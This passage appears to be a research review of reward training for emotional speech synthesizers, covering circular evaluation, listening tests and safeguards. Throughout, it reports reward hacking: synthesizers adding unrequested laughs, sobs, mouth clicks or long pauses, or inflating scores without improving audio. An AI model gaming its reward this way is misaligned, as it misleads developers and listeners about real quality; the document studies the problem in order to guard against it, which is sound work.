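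Li and colleagues' pass-or-fail rule encourages exaggeration less, because a clip that already passes earns no extra reward for a higher probability. Exaggeration still helps somewhat, because a synthesizer's attempts vary and a larger average shift lets more of them pass. In the invented model, a clip passes when its expressiveness exceeds 0.5. If single attempts scatter around the average with a standard deviation of 1, 69% pass with an average shift of 1 and 98% pass with a shift of 2.5.

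Li and colleagues also reward the synthesizer for reaching a requested strength (weak, medium or strong), which they judge by d, the distance of a clip's ratings from neutral speech:

intensity reward = (1 if d is in the requested range, otherwise 0) + exp(−(d − c)² ÷ 2s²)

Here c is the middle of the requested range, and s sets how quickly the second part of the reward declines away from c. If c is 1 and s is 0.5 for a weak emotion, a clip at a distance of 1 gets a reward of 2, while a clip at 2, outside the range, gets 0.14. Overshooting the range lowers this reward but raises DiffRO's.

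*GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025) describes a production synthesizer from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that was trained using GRPO with rewards for pronunciation, voice similarity, emotion and laughter. Its emotion score rose from 0.695 before reward training to 0.720 after training with fixed limits. When the developers loosened the limits by increasing three settings during training to allow freer exploration, the score reached 0.885. They report that pronunciation became less clear as emotion increased, and that very loose limits tended to cause reward hacking. The measured loss of clarity was small, though, with a character error rate of 2.21% under both the fixed and the loosest limits.

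### Laughter in a sentence about a library

DiffRO clearly raises emotion accuracy, at least when measured with emotion2vec+ large. The table gives accuracy before and after training. The first two rows come from Gao and colleagues and the other two from Du and colleagues, who tested the larger CosyVoice 3 model.

| Test | Happy | Sad | Angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2, Chinese | 0.92 → 1.00 | 0.52 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.84 |
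| CosyVoice 2, English | 0.80 → 0.92 | 0.84 → 0.96 | 0.80 → 0.92 |
| CosyVoice 3, words suit the emotion | 0.86 → 0.98 | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.72 → 0.84 |
| CosyVoice 3, words unrelated to it | 0.64 → 0.98 | 0.44 → 0.50 | 0.48 → 0.68 |

All 12 figures rose. Each figure for CosyVoice 2 comes from about 50 clips, so a rise of 8 points means only four more correct clips. But chance is unlikely to explain so many gains in the same direction. The largest gain was 34 points, for CosyVoice 3 on happy speech with unrelated words. Sad speech gained only 6 points in the same test.

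Gao and colleagues used no recordings with emotion labels during this stage, so the synthesizer had only the reward to learn from. It learned to add laughter, sobs and breaths. Their published examples include different emotional versions of a sentence about a quiet, comfortable new library in the neighbourhood. One version has an audible breath and another has a laugh, although the sentence isn't funny and the text contains no instruction to laugh.

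The synthesizer could probably already make these sounds, since CosyVoice models can produce laughter and breaths when a user marks them in the text. Training seems to have made the sounds more likely whenever they helped the reward model identify the target emotion.

Some separate evidence suggests that laughter raises emotion scores. The GLM-TTS developers gave the voice an extra reward for actually laughing where the text contained written laughter such as "ha ha". Raising the weight of this reward from 2 to 10 increased the emotion score from 0.64 to 0.72, although training already included a reward for emotion in both cases.

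Gao and colleagues call the laughs and sobs an "intriguing finding" about how the system conveys emotion. Listeners may want these sounds in an audiobook. A funeral home would be unlikely to want its automated voice to sob while saying "I'm sorry for your loss", even though sobbing could well raise the recognizer's probability of "sad". Gao and colleagues did not ask listeners to judge the emotion, so their results can't show whether people liked the added sounds.

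A synthesizer's reward can rise while its audio barely changes. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues trained CosyVoice 2 to produce speech with a quality score of 2 out of 5, to test how well they could control quality. The reward model's score for the tokens dropped from 3.82 to 2.20, close to the target. A separate quality model scored the finished audio at 3.77, hardly less than the original 3.84. The stages that turn tokens into sound had learned from clean recordings and removed most of the intended damage. The same thing could happen with emotion, since the reward model scores the tokens rather than the audio that customers hear.

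Emotion rewards can also make the words harder to understand. When Nie and colleagues removed the rewards for correct content from their system, its word error rate rose from 4.02% to 13.61%. Emotion similarity fell from 0.672 to 0.584, so the finished speech didn't become more emotional either. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026), a paper on training voices for role-play, calls the extreme form of this failure "expressive gibberish".

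### When the same recognizer supplies the labels and the grade

The evidence for DiffRO's accuracy gains is circular because emotion2vec+ large both labelled the data for Gao and colleagues' reward model and graded the synthesizer trained with that reward model. Du and colleagues graded CosyVoice 3 with the same classifier.

Because this test is circular, accuracy would rise whether the synthesizer had learned to sound happy or had learned what emotion2vec+ mistakes for happiness. The gains may be real, but accuracy alone can't confirm them. The reward model also agreed with the human labels on only 66% of the IEMOCAP clips used to test it.

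Liu and colleagues had a similar problem in 2021, because they used the same recognizer design to train i-ETTS and to compare it with two competitors. i-ETTS scored 82.8%, against 73.8% and 78.2%. But the 15 participants in their listening test also preferred i-ETTS for all five emotions, which gives the recognizer-based ranking of i-ETTS as best some independent support.

Nie and colleagues argue that their evaluation avoids circularity because they trained with a reward model that takes tokens as input and scored the finished audio with outside recognizers. This does prevent training from directly maximizing the published scores. But the reward model's training labels came from the same two families of recognizer as the published scores, so the synthesizer could still learn any mistakes those recognizers make.

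In Nie and colleagues' listening test, participants gave IndexTTS2 the highest average rating for emotion, 3.69 out of 5, although it had the lowest emotion similarity of the five systems. Nie and colleagues' own system had the second-highest rating, 3.65, and the highest emotion similarity. The two ratings are too close to rank these systems, but a developer who relied on similarity alone would have rejected IndexTTS2 first.

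The most useful check comes from Gao, Guo and Qin (2026), in *Post-Training Zero-Shot TTS for Fine-Grained Emotion and Duration Control*. They trained CosyVoice 2 to change emotion partway through a sentence, using GRPO and a recognizer called MERaLiON-SER as the reward model. They then measured how often each part of a sentence had the right emotion, once with MERaLiON and once with emotion2vec+ large, which had played no part in the reward:

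| System and test | MERaLiON (gave the reward) | emotion2vec+ large (separate) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 55.3% | 42.7% |
| After training on the emotion reward | 89.8% | 68.9% |
| Later version, neutral wording | 71.4% | 40.8% |
| Competitor TED-TTS, neutral wording | 48.8% | 41.4% |

The gain was 34.5 points when measured with MERaLiON and 26.2 with emotion2vec+, so about three quarters of it carried over to emotion2vec+. On sentences with neutral wording, the new system led TED-TTS by almost 23 points when scored by MERaLiON but had no advantage when scored by emotion2vec+. It did keep a small lead on emotion2vec+, 16.8% to 13.2%, when every part of a sentence had to be right. A developer who had used only MERaLiON would have greatly overestimated the improvement on neutral wording.

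Gao, Guo and Qin then played human listeners clips on which the two recognizers disagreed. Of 360 votes, 46% matched MERaLiON's label, 33% matched emotion2vec+'s and 57% matched the emotion requested in the instructions. MERaLiON agreed with listeners more often on these clips, so its higher scores can't all be due to reward hacking. With neutral wording, only 38% of 81 votes matched the requested emotion, compared with 20% for guessing among five emotions.

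Listeners heard only the clips on which the two recognizers disagreed, so the test missed any clip in which both mistook the same odd sound for happiness. A random sample of clips would have caught such cases and also shown how often people recognize the requested emotion overall.

### A case where listeners heard the improvement

EMORL-TTS is the best evidence that training on a recognizer's score can work. Li and colleagues used a classifier from the emotion2vec family for the reward and evaluated the speech with emotion2vec+ large, so their automatic results are circular too. But they also had 30 people identify the emotions in 100 shuffled clips, and those listeners identified EMORL-TTS's emotions correctly 89% of the time.

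| System | Classifier | Listeners, published average | Listeners, recomputed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMORL-TTS | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Emosphere++ | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| EMORL-TTS before GRPO | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| EmoSpeech | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| CosyVoice 2 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The last column is necessary because two published averages don't match the figures for single emotions. EmoSpeech's five figures average 0.66, not the published 0.78, and Emosphere++'s average 0.78, not the published 0.74. With the recomputed averages, listeners rank all five systems in the same order as the classifier, assuming the mistakes are in the averages and not in the figures for single emotions.

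GRPO raised accuracy by 13 points according to listeners but only 7 according to the classifier. Reward hacking would normally produce a larger gain on the classifier than with listeners. Naturalness ratings didn't fall either, at 4.92 out of 5 before GRPO and 4.94 after, although ratings so close to the maximum leave little room to detect a difference.

The agreement is weaker for single emotions. The classifier recognized anger in 91% of EmoSpeech's angry clips, but listeners recognized it in only 51%. For CosyVoice 2, the figures were 56% and 23%. The classifier can therefore label a voice angry when many people don't hear anger, and a different training run might have produced such a voice. For EMORL-TTS itself, listeners and the classifier both recognized anger in 93% of the angry clips.

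Several features of the training may have helped. The synthesizer first learned from labelled recordings of actors, the emotion reward was capped, and the intensity reward favoured matching the requested strength over maximizing it. Li and colleagues didn't test these features separately, so it isn't clear which mattered.

Exaggerated delivery could also have contributed to the 89%, because listeners had to name the emotion and exaggeration makes that easier. A voice like a children's television presenter's could do very well on such a test and still be unsuitable for a clinic.

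In a second test, which addressed strength more directly, listeners heard pairs of clips made at different intensity settings and chose the stronger one. Averaged over four emotions, their choices matched the settings on 69% of the weak and medium pairs, 78% of the medium and strong pairs, and 83% of the weak and strong pairs, where guessing would give 50%. (These averages are also recomputed, because the published ones don't match the figures for single emotions.) A developer who found the medium setting excessive could therefore usually get weaker emotion by choosing the weak setting, but nobody asked the listeners which setting they preferred.

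### Do trained voices overact?

Experiments have demonstrated part of the case. DiffRO has produced unrequested laughs and sobs, and loosening the limits on training has raised emotion scores but made the speech somewhat less clear. In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report a listening test in which DiffRO made a voice more emotional but somewhat less natural than ordinary fine-tuning did. They attribute the lower naturalness to artifacts such as mouth clicks.

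None of these studies asked listeners whether a delivery was too strong, so it is still an inference that trained voices express emotion more strongly than people want. The inference follows from how the rewards work, and the unprompted laughter fits it. Nie and colleagues write that recent GRPO methods push synthesizers "toward higher emotional intensity". They also call IndexTTS2's delivery "overly intense yet stereotyped", but this is their own opinion, and they attribute the intensity to how the system represents emotion, not to a reward. Their listeners rated IndexTTS2 highest for emotion and lowest for naturalness, though both differences were small.

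Listening tests on related questions give mixed support. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) compared listeners with five automatic judges of speech quality, using human recordings in which the same speakers say the same words with different emotions. Listeners preferred the happy version to the neutral one only 41% of the time, while the judges chose it 53% of the time on average. A synthesizer trained on the judge that most favoured happy speech would probably sound more cheerful than people like. However, these judges assess general quality, whereas an emotion recognizer with "happy" as its target would favour the happy version by design.

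In *Using VAEs and Normalizing Flows for One-shot Text-To-Speech Synthesis of Expressive Speech* (2019), listeners rated two expressive synthesizers as more natural than a neutral one when the reference recording had low or medium emotional intensity. At high intensity, the neutral system scored 66.6 out of 100 for naturalness, and the expressive ones scored 63.9 and 60.3. This matches the rise and fall assumed for listeners in the invented model, but the drop could also mean that these synthesizers handled intense speech badly.

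Two other studies provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026) found that exaggerated prosody made synthetic speech sound less natural, although the ratings stayed high. In *EmojiVoice* (2025), a study of expressive robot voices, participants described one assistant as "a bit too much in the emotions". A language model had chosen the emotion for each line, and the researchers suspect this made the script too dramatic. Neither study used a voice trained on a recognizer's score.

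Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, asked people which of two voices sounded more human and which they would rather talk to. More pitch variation tended to make a voice more appealing to talk to. Some reward for expressiveness could therefore improve a customer service voice, particularly one that starts out monotonous.

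A developer could run a simple, direct test for overacting by saving copies of a synthesizer at several points during reward training and having each copy speak the same sentences. The developer would tell listeners the situation, such as a clinic phoning with good news, and ask them to rate each delivery as too weak, about right or too strong. If training causes overacting, the share of "too strong" ratings should grow while the recognizer's score is still rising. The developer could then keep the copy with the most "about right" ratings, even if a later one had earned a higher reward.

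## How can the reward be made harder to game?

Wang and colleagues found that a synthesizer trained with DiffRO learned to add unnatural mouth clicks and harsh plosives, the bursts of air in consonants such as "p" and "t". These sounds raised the reward but made the speech worse. DiffRO is especially prone to this because it calculates how each speech token affects the reward, so training quickly exploits any error in the reward model. Their method, RRPO, keeps DiffRO's training procedure but repairs the reward model.

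### Three repairs to the reward model

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the emotion classifier of a pretrained reward model on 10,000 Mandarin clips of one male speaker, which people had labelled with five emotions. They added three techniques to the fine-tuning.

*Label smoothing* is meant to correct overconfidence. It takes a small share ε of the label's probability and spreads it over all K emotions:

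smoothed label = (1 − ε) × original label + ε ÷ K

Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 and five emotions sets the target for a happy clip to 0.92 for "happy" and 0.02 for each of the others. Wang and colleagues define the reward as the negative of the classifier's training error, so smoothing could also discourage exaggeration. If the other four emotions share the remaining probability equally, the reward is −0.39 when the classifier gives "happy" 0.92, but falls to −0.49 at 0.99 and −0.66 at 0.999, whereas the ordinary log score would keep rising. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this effect, which occurs only if the smoothed labels are still used while the synthesizer trains.

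*Energy-adaptive mixup* deals with abrupt boundaries between emotions, where a tiny change in the sound can flip the label. The training program overlays part of one clip on another, covering at most half of it, after scaling the added part to the energy

E(added) = E(original) ÷ 10^(r ÷ 10)

Here r is a randomly chosen ratio in decibels, so an r of 10 makes the added speech a tenth as strong. The classifier then has to fit both labels:

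error = (1 − λ) × error on the original label + λ × error on the added clip's label

The weight λ depends on how long and how strong the added part is, so a short, quiet piece of angry speech in a happy clip should change the output only a little. This may help against clicks, since a 20-millisecond click covers 0.5% of a four-second clip, although the program mixed in speech rather than clicks.

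*Adversarial training* reduces sensitivity to small distortions. For each clip, the program finds the direction in which a change to the embedding would increase the error most, and shifts the embedding that way:

δ = 0.5 × ∇L ÷ |∇L|

∇L is the gradient of the error L, and dividing it by its length gives every shift the same size, 0.5. The classifier still has to produce the right label after the shift, and its error on the shifted embeddings counts half as much as its ordinary error. Wang and colleagues did not measure how far a mouth click moves an embedding, so it isn't clear whether this protection covers clicks.

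### How strong the evidence for RRPO is

Twenty native Mandarin speakers rated 50 utterances from each system on a scale from 1 to 5. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

| System | Emotion | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 2 | 3.27 ± 0.09 | 3.65 ± 0.06 |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 3.52 ± 0.06 | 3.72 ± 0.07 |
| With DiffRO | 3.65 ± 0.11 | 3.61 ± 0.13 |
| With RRPO | 3.78 ± 0.08 | 3.81 ± 0.09 |

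RRPO scored highest for both naturalness and emotion. It led DiffRO by 0.20 in naturalness and 0.13 in emotion. If the ratings were independent samples, the uncertainties in these leads would be ±0.16 and ±0.14, so the naturalness lead would be unlikely to be due to chance, but the emotion lead could be.

The evidence that DiffRO had made the voice less natural is weaker. Its naturalness rating was 0.11 below that of ordinary fine-tuning, but the margin of error on that difference is about 0.15. The same people rated every system, so comparing each listener's ratings might settle the matter, but Wang and colleagues published only averages. They also didn't report how often clicks occurred before and after the repairs, so listeners may have preferred RRPO for some other reason. The result may not hold for other voices either, because they used the same 10,000 clips of one man to fine-tune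 the synthesizer, correct the reward model and train with the reward.

Wang and colleagues also tested the reward model as an ordinary recognizer, adding one repair at a time:

| Reward model | IEMOCAP (English) | MER2023 (Mandarin) | ESD (Mandarin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRO's | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| Plus label smoothing | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
| Plus mixup | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
| Plus adversarial training (RRPO) | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

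The full version was the most accurate on only one of the three corpora. The table also has no row for fine-tuning on the 10,000 clips without repairs, so some of the improvement may come from the extra human labels.

Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model that works on varied recordings is harder to game. The claim is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because none of these corpora contains synthetic speech optimized to raise a score. A classifier could label every IEMOCAP clip correctly and still give a higher probability of "happy" to any clip that contains a click. A direct test would insert clicks into neutral recordings and measure how much each reward model's output changed.

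### Retraining on the synthesizer's own speech

Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis*, came closer to a direct test, although they studied speaking style rather than emotion. They wanted a Cantonese voice that suits older listeners. Healthcare professionals recorded 125 texts twice, once as they would speak to older adults and once like a newsreader. The researchers then trained a reward model to prefer the first style.

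The synthesizer raised this reward by pausing more. Its versions of the test recordings contained 11.5 seconds of silence on average, compared with 5.4 in the professionals' recordings. Eight older adults rated the reward-trained speech 2.70 out of 5, and speech from a version without reward training 3.55. In a published example, the reward model scored two synthetic versions at 3.50 and 3.67, and the professional's recording at 2.67.

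Han and colleagues then added the synthesizer's output to the reward model's training data, ranking it below the professionals' recordings but above the newsreader style. They retrained the reward model, trained the synthesizer again and repeated the cycle five times. A second stage used texts for which they had no recordings. Afterwards the average silence was back to 5.4 seconds, and the listeners' rating had risen from 2.70 to 3.78, compared with 3.45 for the professionals. The improvement was statistically significant, but with eight listeners and ten utterances per system, the comparison with the professionals is uncertain.

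A developer could treat DiffRO's clicks and unrequested laughs in the same way. This requires recordings that set the right standard, and each round can correct only faults the synthesizer has already produced.

### Separating the words from the delivery

HPRO mainly addresses another failure, in which training with an emotion reward garbles the words. Nie and colleagues blame two features of earlier training methods. These methods use speech tokens that carry words and emotion together, so strengthening the emotion can alter the words. They also score each whole sentence only once for emotion, which gives little guidance on which of its many tokens to change.

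Their reward model therefore splits the tokens into two streams. The content stream has 1,296 possible codes and learns only from transcription. The style stream has just 64, which leaves little room for information about the words, and it learns from the outputs of emotion2vec+ large and the audEERING regressor. Training then adds rewards in three stages, each of which compares the generated speech with a human recording of the same sentence:

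| Rewards in use | What the new reward compares | Word error rate | Word-level CCC | Emotion similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned CosyVoice 2) | – | 5.42% | 0.297 | 0.641 |
| Frame | Content and style codes, moment by moment | 4.85% | 0.332 | 0.650 |
| Frame and word | Ratings of each word, and the transcript | 3.99% | 0.350 | 0.653 |
| Frame, word and sentence | Emotion probabilities for the whole clip | 4.02% | 0.339 | 0.672 |

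The total error that training minimizes is a weighted sum:

total = Σ weight × error, over all rewards in use and the KL penalty

In the last stage, the transcript has a weight of 5 and the sentence's emotion only 0.5, so the synthesizer gains little reward from stronger emotion if the words become less accurate. The comparison with a recording also discourages exaggeration, because a delivery much stronger than the actor's increases the error. *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026) similarly scores each clip against a human recording of the same words by the same speaker. Unlike DiffRO, both methods need recordings with the right delivery.

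The experiments clearly support the rewards for content, since word errors more than tripled without them. The evidence for the other two ideas is weaker. Nie and colleagues did not test all the rewards with unsplit tokens. They also list identical figures for the full system in their tests of staged training and of training with all rewards at once, so it isn't clear whether the stages helped. A version meant to imitate DiffRO, which split the tokens but left out the frame rewards and word ratings, came close to the full system, with a similarity of 0.662 and 4.35% word errors.

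The same two recognizers supervised the style stream and supplied the published scores, so the evaluation is partly circular, although Nie and colleagues claim otherwise. In the table, adding the word ratings raised word-level CCC, which comes from the audEERING regressor. Adding the sentence reward raised emotion similarity but lowered word-level CCC. The scores would follow this pattern whether the delivery had really improved or the synthesizer had learned each recognizer's mistakes.

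Listeners rated HPRO's emotion only 0.12 points above CosyVoice 2's, and they rated IndexTTS2 highest despite its low emotion similarity. Part of this conflict may arise because listeners judged whether the emotion suited the words, whereas similarity measures closeness to one particular recording. A reward for copying that recording could penalize a different reading that people like just as much.

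### Which safeguard for which failure?

Developers can also leave the recognizer as it is and limit what the synthesizer gains from its mistakes. The main options protect against different failures:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target band | Exaggerated or incomplete emotion | The recognizer puts the band in the wrong place |
| Penalty for leaving the original model | Drastic changes to the speech | A small change earns a large undeserved reward |
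| Rewards for intelligibility and naturalness | Garbled words and poor sound | The delivery becomes flat or unsuitable |
| Training on rankings | Chasing a recognizer's score | The ranked examples are themselves exaggerated |
| Held-out judge | Gains that exist only on the reward model | Both judges make the same mistake |

### Bands and penalties

A *target band* rewards a clip when its predicted score falls within a chosen range, as the intensity reward in EMORL-TTS does. This is the most direct way to discourage exaggeration, but it depends on the regressor's accuracy. If the regressor rates a voice as closer to neutral than it sounds, training will push the delivery past the intended strength.

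Li and colleagues also limited their reward for emphasis. Part of it compares the loudness of the stressed word with the sentence average, and this part stops increasing once the word reaches twice the average, so making the word even louder earns no extra reward.

Limits can also prevent a synthesizer from ignoring part of a request. Zhou, Hong and Feng (2026), in *Sequential Trajectories and Simultaneous Blending*, trained CosyVoice 3 to express several emotions in one sentence. For emotions in sequence, their reward is

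0.7 × average probability + 0.3 × lowest probability

where each probability is emotion2vec+ large's estimate for the emotion requested in that part. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 have a higher average than three of 0.60, but earn only 0.47 against 0.60. For two emotions at once, a penalty applies until the weaker one makes up at least 5% of the blend by their measure. Without that penalty, an automatic judge's rating of how naturally the emotions combined fell from 3.24 to 3.05 out of 5.

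The KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from the original, is a more general safeguard, and research on text models supports it. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising the penalty's strength from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but produced answers that won more comparisons, and capping the reward had a similar effect. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), periodically resetting the penalty's reference point to the current model improved true quality at a similar reward.

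However, the penalty measures how much the output has changed, and a harmful change can be small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that the penalty fails when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few rare outputs get enormous undeserved rewards. A model can then produce those outputs just often enough to raise its average reward while barely changing on average. A classifier's probability can't exceed 1, which rules out the extreme case, but milder versions remain. Han and colleagues kept their reward between 0 and 1 and used a KL penalty of 0.1, and their synthesizer still learned to pause.

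Developers can also stop training early. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method for text models that finds the point where true quality starts to fall as reward rises, then trains only up to that point. For emotional speech, finding that point would require human listeners to judge the output.

### Adding other rewards

Combining an emotion reward with others stops the synthesizer from sacrificing everything else for emotion, but the developer has to combine them carefully. Suppose the emotion probability varies by 0.3 across a batch of clips, while intelligibility varies by only 0.01. In a plain sum, emotion would decide almost every comparison. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *FlowTTS-GRPO*, divide each reward by its standard deviation across the batch, so that the chosen weights have the intended effect:

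reward = Σ weight × (score ÷ standard deviation of that score)

Han and colleagues used a *harmonic mean*, which is low whenever either score is low:

reward = 2 × a × b ÷ (a + b)

A clip that scores 0.95 for style and 0.20 for pronunciation gets a combined score of 0.33, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.58. However, this safeguard did not penalize the long pauses either, because a speaker can pause at length and still pronounce every word clearly.

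There is some evidence that listeners prefer speech from models trained on combined rewards. *Post-Training Speech Enhancement Language Models with Perceptual Rewards* (2026), which is about cleaning up noisy recordings, combined scores for quality, naturalness and intelligibility. Listeners preferred the result to what training on any single score produced.

The extra rewards can also make the speech worse. *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (Shin, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) trained a Korean call-centre voice mainly to be easy to transcribe. Character errors fell from 2.9% to 2.2%, but the voice became nearly monotone and ranked last of nine in a listening test. Under the usual interpretation of its Elo score, a rating computed from wins and losses, listeners would choose the untrained version about 91% of the time. When the researchers added a reward for sounding like the right speaker,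 many clips never ended and errors rose to 42.6%.

Training directly on people's choices between pairs of clips, with 200 new pairs per round, worked better. The second round produced the highest-ranked voice, though it would be expected to win only about 56% of comparisons with the untrained version. The third round's voice ranked below the untrained version.

### Ranking clips by the requested strength

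Another way to avoid a recognizer's mistakes is to train without its score. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Emo-LiPO*, train a synthesizer on ranked lists of five clips with the same words. For a request to sound slightly happy, the order is slightly happy, moderately happy, extremely happy, neutral and then another emotion. Each clip's score is

s = β × ln(P(clip) now ÷ P(clip) before this training)

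and training minimizes

loss = −Σ λᵢⱼ × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

over all pairs in which clip i ranks above clip j. The weight λᵢⱼ is larger for clips further apart in the list. By the published formula, the pair of first and last clips counts about nine times as much as the pair of first and second.

When the request is for slightly happy speech, such speech therefore ranks above extremely happy speech, which a reward for sounding happy would not ensure. But extremely happy speech still ranks above neutral speech, even though neutral speech might well be the less harmful mistake for a clinic or a funeral home.

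The ranking also depends on the clips, which Lin and colleagues generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts, using prompts for three strengths of each emotion. People checked the order of the development and test clips, and 91% passed, but they didn't check the order of the training clips. If GPT-4o-mini-tts produces exaggerated speech when prompted for moderate happiness, the new synthesizer will learn to do the same.

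Five annotators compared Emo-LiPO with other systems. For control of intensity, they preferred it to the original CosyVoice in 86% of comparisons, but to a version trained on pairs of clips that differed in emotional strength in only 58%. Most of the benefit may therefore come from showing the synthesizer different strengths of the same emotion, and less from ranking whole lists. For speech quality, however, the annotators preferred Emo-LiPO to the version trained on pairs in 89% of comparisons.

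### A judge kept out of training

A *held-out judge* is a model that isn't used in the reward and scores the finished synthesizer. It can reveal gaming but doesn't prevent it. For example, the gains measured by MERaLiON-SER shrank or disappeared when emotion2vec+ large was used as the held-out judge.

Checking with a separate model can also confirm an improvement. Wang, Tian and colleagues rewarded CosyVoice 3 for matching a speaker's voice. Similarity on Chinese speech rose from 0.830 to 0.859 when measured by the reward model, and from 0.777 to 0.804 when measured by a separate model. Ten native speakers of each test language also tended to prefer the trained voices. This close agreement suggests that the synthesizer did copy voices better, but voice similarity may be easier to judge than emotion.

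Using different models for the reward and the judge does not guarantee an independent judgment. Zhou and colleagues used emotion2vec+ large for the reward and the audio-language model Qwen3-Omni as the judge. Training with the reward raised Qwen3-Omni's average rating for emotions in sequence only from 3.24 to 3.33. Another version of Qwen3-Omni had also written the descriptions used to build the training data, so the judge and synthesizer could share some mistakes. Their listening test is better evidence. Four listeners made 80 comparisons between the new system and CosyVoice 3, and the new system's win rate was 32 percentage points higher than its loss rate.

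A held-out judge also loses its value if developers consult it too often. Suppose 20 versions of a synthesizer are equally good, and chance moves each one's held-out accuracy up or down with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring version will score about 1.9 points above its true level on average, and a developer who keeps it will report an improvement that doesn't exist. The developer can avoid this by choosing the version with one judge and reporting the score from another, or by having new listeners rate the chosen version on sentences that weren't used to choose it.

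## Do audio-language models or judges trained on listeners' choices do better?

A judge trained on listeners' choices is better than emotion2vec at picking which of two synthetic clips is emotionally closer to a reference, but it still picks the wrong one in a quarter of the clear cases. A developer can ask a general *audio-language model*, a large language model that accepts audio, directly whether "I'm sorry for your loss" sounds gentle, which isn't possible with a recognizer that has a fixed list of emotions. But the model's answer often depends more on the words than on the delivery.

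### How to ask for a verdict

An audio-language model uses an encoder to turn a recording into lists of numbers in the format the language model uses for text. The model takes these lists and a written prompt as input and writes an answer. The prompt therefore specifies what the model should judge and on what scale.

To have a model judge a single clip, the developer gives it the audio and a description of the intended delivery. An example prompt in *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (2026) includes the transcript, the intended emotion and arousal level, and instructions to act as a speech reviewer and consider only the sound. For the condolence, the intended delivery might be "compassionate, low arousal".

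A prompt can also include a rubric. *STEB* (2026), a benchmark for speech translation, has a five-point scale for how well the emotion in two clips matches. A 5 means the emotion, its intensity and the speaker's subtler attitude are basically the same, and a 4 allows a slight difference in intensity. Listeners rated clips on this scale as a check on the benchmark's automatic judge.

Developers often join two clips into one file to compare them. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Gemini was told that a second of silence separates the clips and asked for a short justification followed by "1", "2" or "tie". In the paper's comparisons of emotional with neutral recordings, swapping the order of the clips shifted the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro by an average of 0.68, on a scale where 0 is a loss and 1 is a win. Developers should therefore run every comparison in both orders and average the results.

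Several speech synthesis benchmarks already use such judges. According to *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), InstructTTSEval uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether speech follows a written style instruction, and EmergentTTS-Eval uses it to compare each synthesizer with a fixed competitor. A third project, AnyAudio-Judge, trained its own judge, which checks each requirement in an instruction separately and combines the resulting probabilities into one score.

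### When the words give the answer away

Ge and colleagues, who tested emotion2vec on synthetic speech, also asked Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o Audio to name the emotion in human recordings. On two collections in which the words usually reveal the emotion, the models averaged 73.3% accuracy. On TESS and CREMA-D, where actors speak the same words in different emotions, they averaged only 19.6%. Random guessing among the seven emotions in the prompt would average about 14%.

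The collections differ in more than their wording, so this contrast alone doesn't prove that the models were relying on the words. Ge and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore the text completely, judge only the sound and not fall back on "neutral" when unsure, but the results did not improve.

Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a similar pattern. It recognized the emotion in 65% of human clips from IEMOCAP, where the dialogue varies, but in only 22% of those from TESS. It scored slightly higher on synthetic versions (72% and 27%), although annotators had removed unclear clips from the synthetic sets. Ge and colleagues list Gemini among the models that have particular trouble with synthetic speech, but these figures suggest that it has trouble with delivery in human speech too.

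Training can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. After Ge and colleagues fine-tuned a small audio-language model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, on labelled human and synthetic speech, it correctly labelled 96% of synthetic TESS clips. On synthetic CREMA-D sentences, which it had not trained on, it scored 69% for familiar synthesizers and 57% for new ones. The retrained emotion2vec classifier described earlier had scored 33% and 49%, respectively.

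Experiments in which the words contradict the voice give more direct evidence. In *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026) gave six open models recordings along with text that contradicted the voice, such as cheerful text with an angry tone. The models followed the text 78% of the time. In the model they studied most closely, a simple probe could read the speaker's gender perfectly from the audio information that reached the language model, but the model did not use that information. Emotion is harder to detect than gender, though, and two of the six models did little better than guessing, or worse, at naming emotions from audio alone.

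*DEAF* (2026), a similar benchmark, tested models on speech whose words conflicted with its emotional tone. The models' robustness scores for emotional tone were between 0.9% and 24.8%, even though people could still identify the tone.

Conflicts between words and voice also cause errors in recordings that weren't designed to contain them. Jing and Laban (2026), in *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, estimated the valence, arousal and dominance of the words and of the voice separately, then measured how far apart they were. A larger mismatch raised the odds that a model would name the wrong emotion from the audio in acted, conversational and spontaneous speech, though one of the three models did not show this pattern on the acted recordings. A condolence spoken in a cheerful voice has this kind of mismatch, so a model may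 do worst on the clips a developer most needs to catch.

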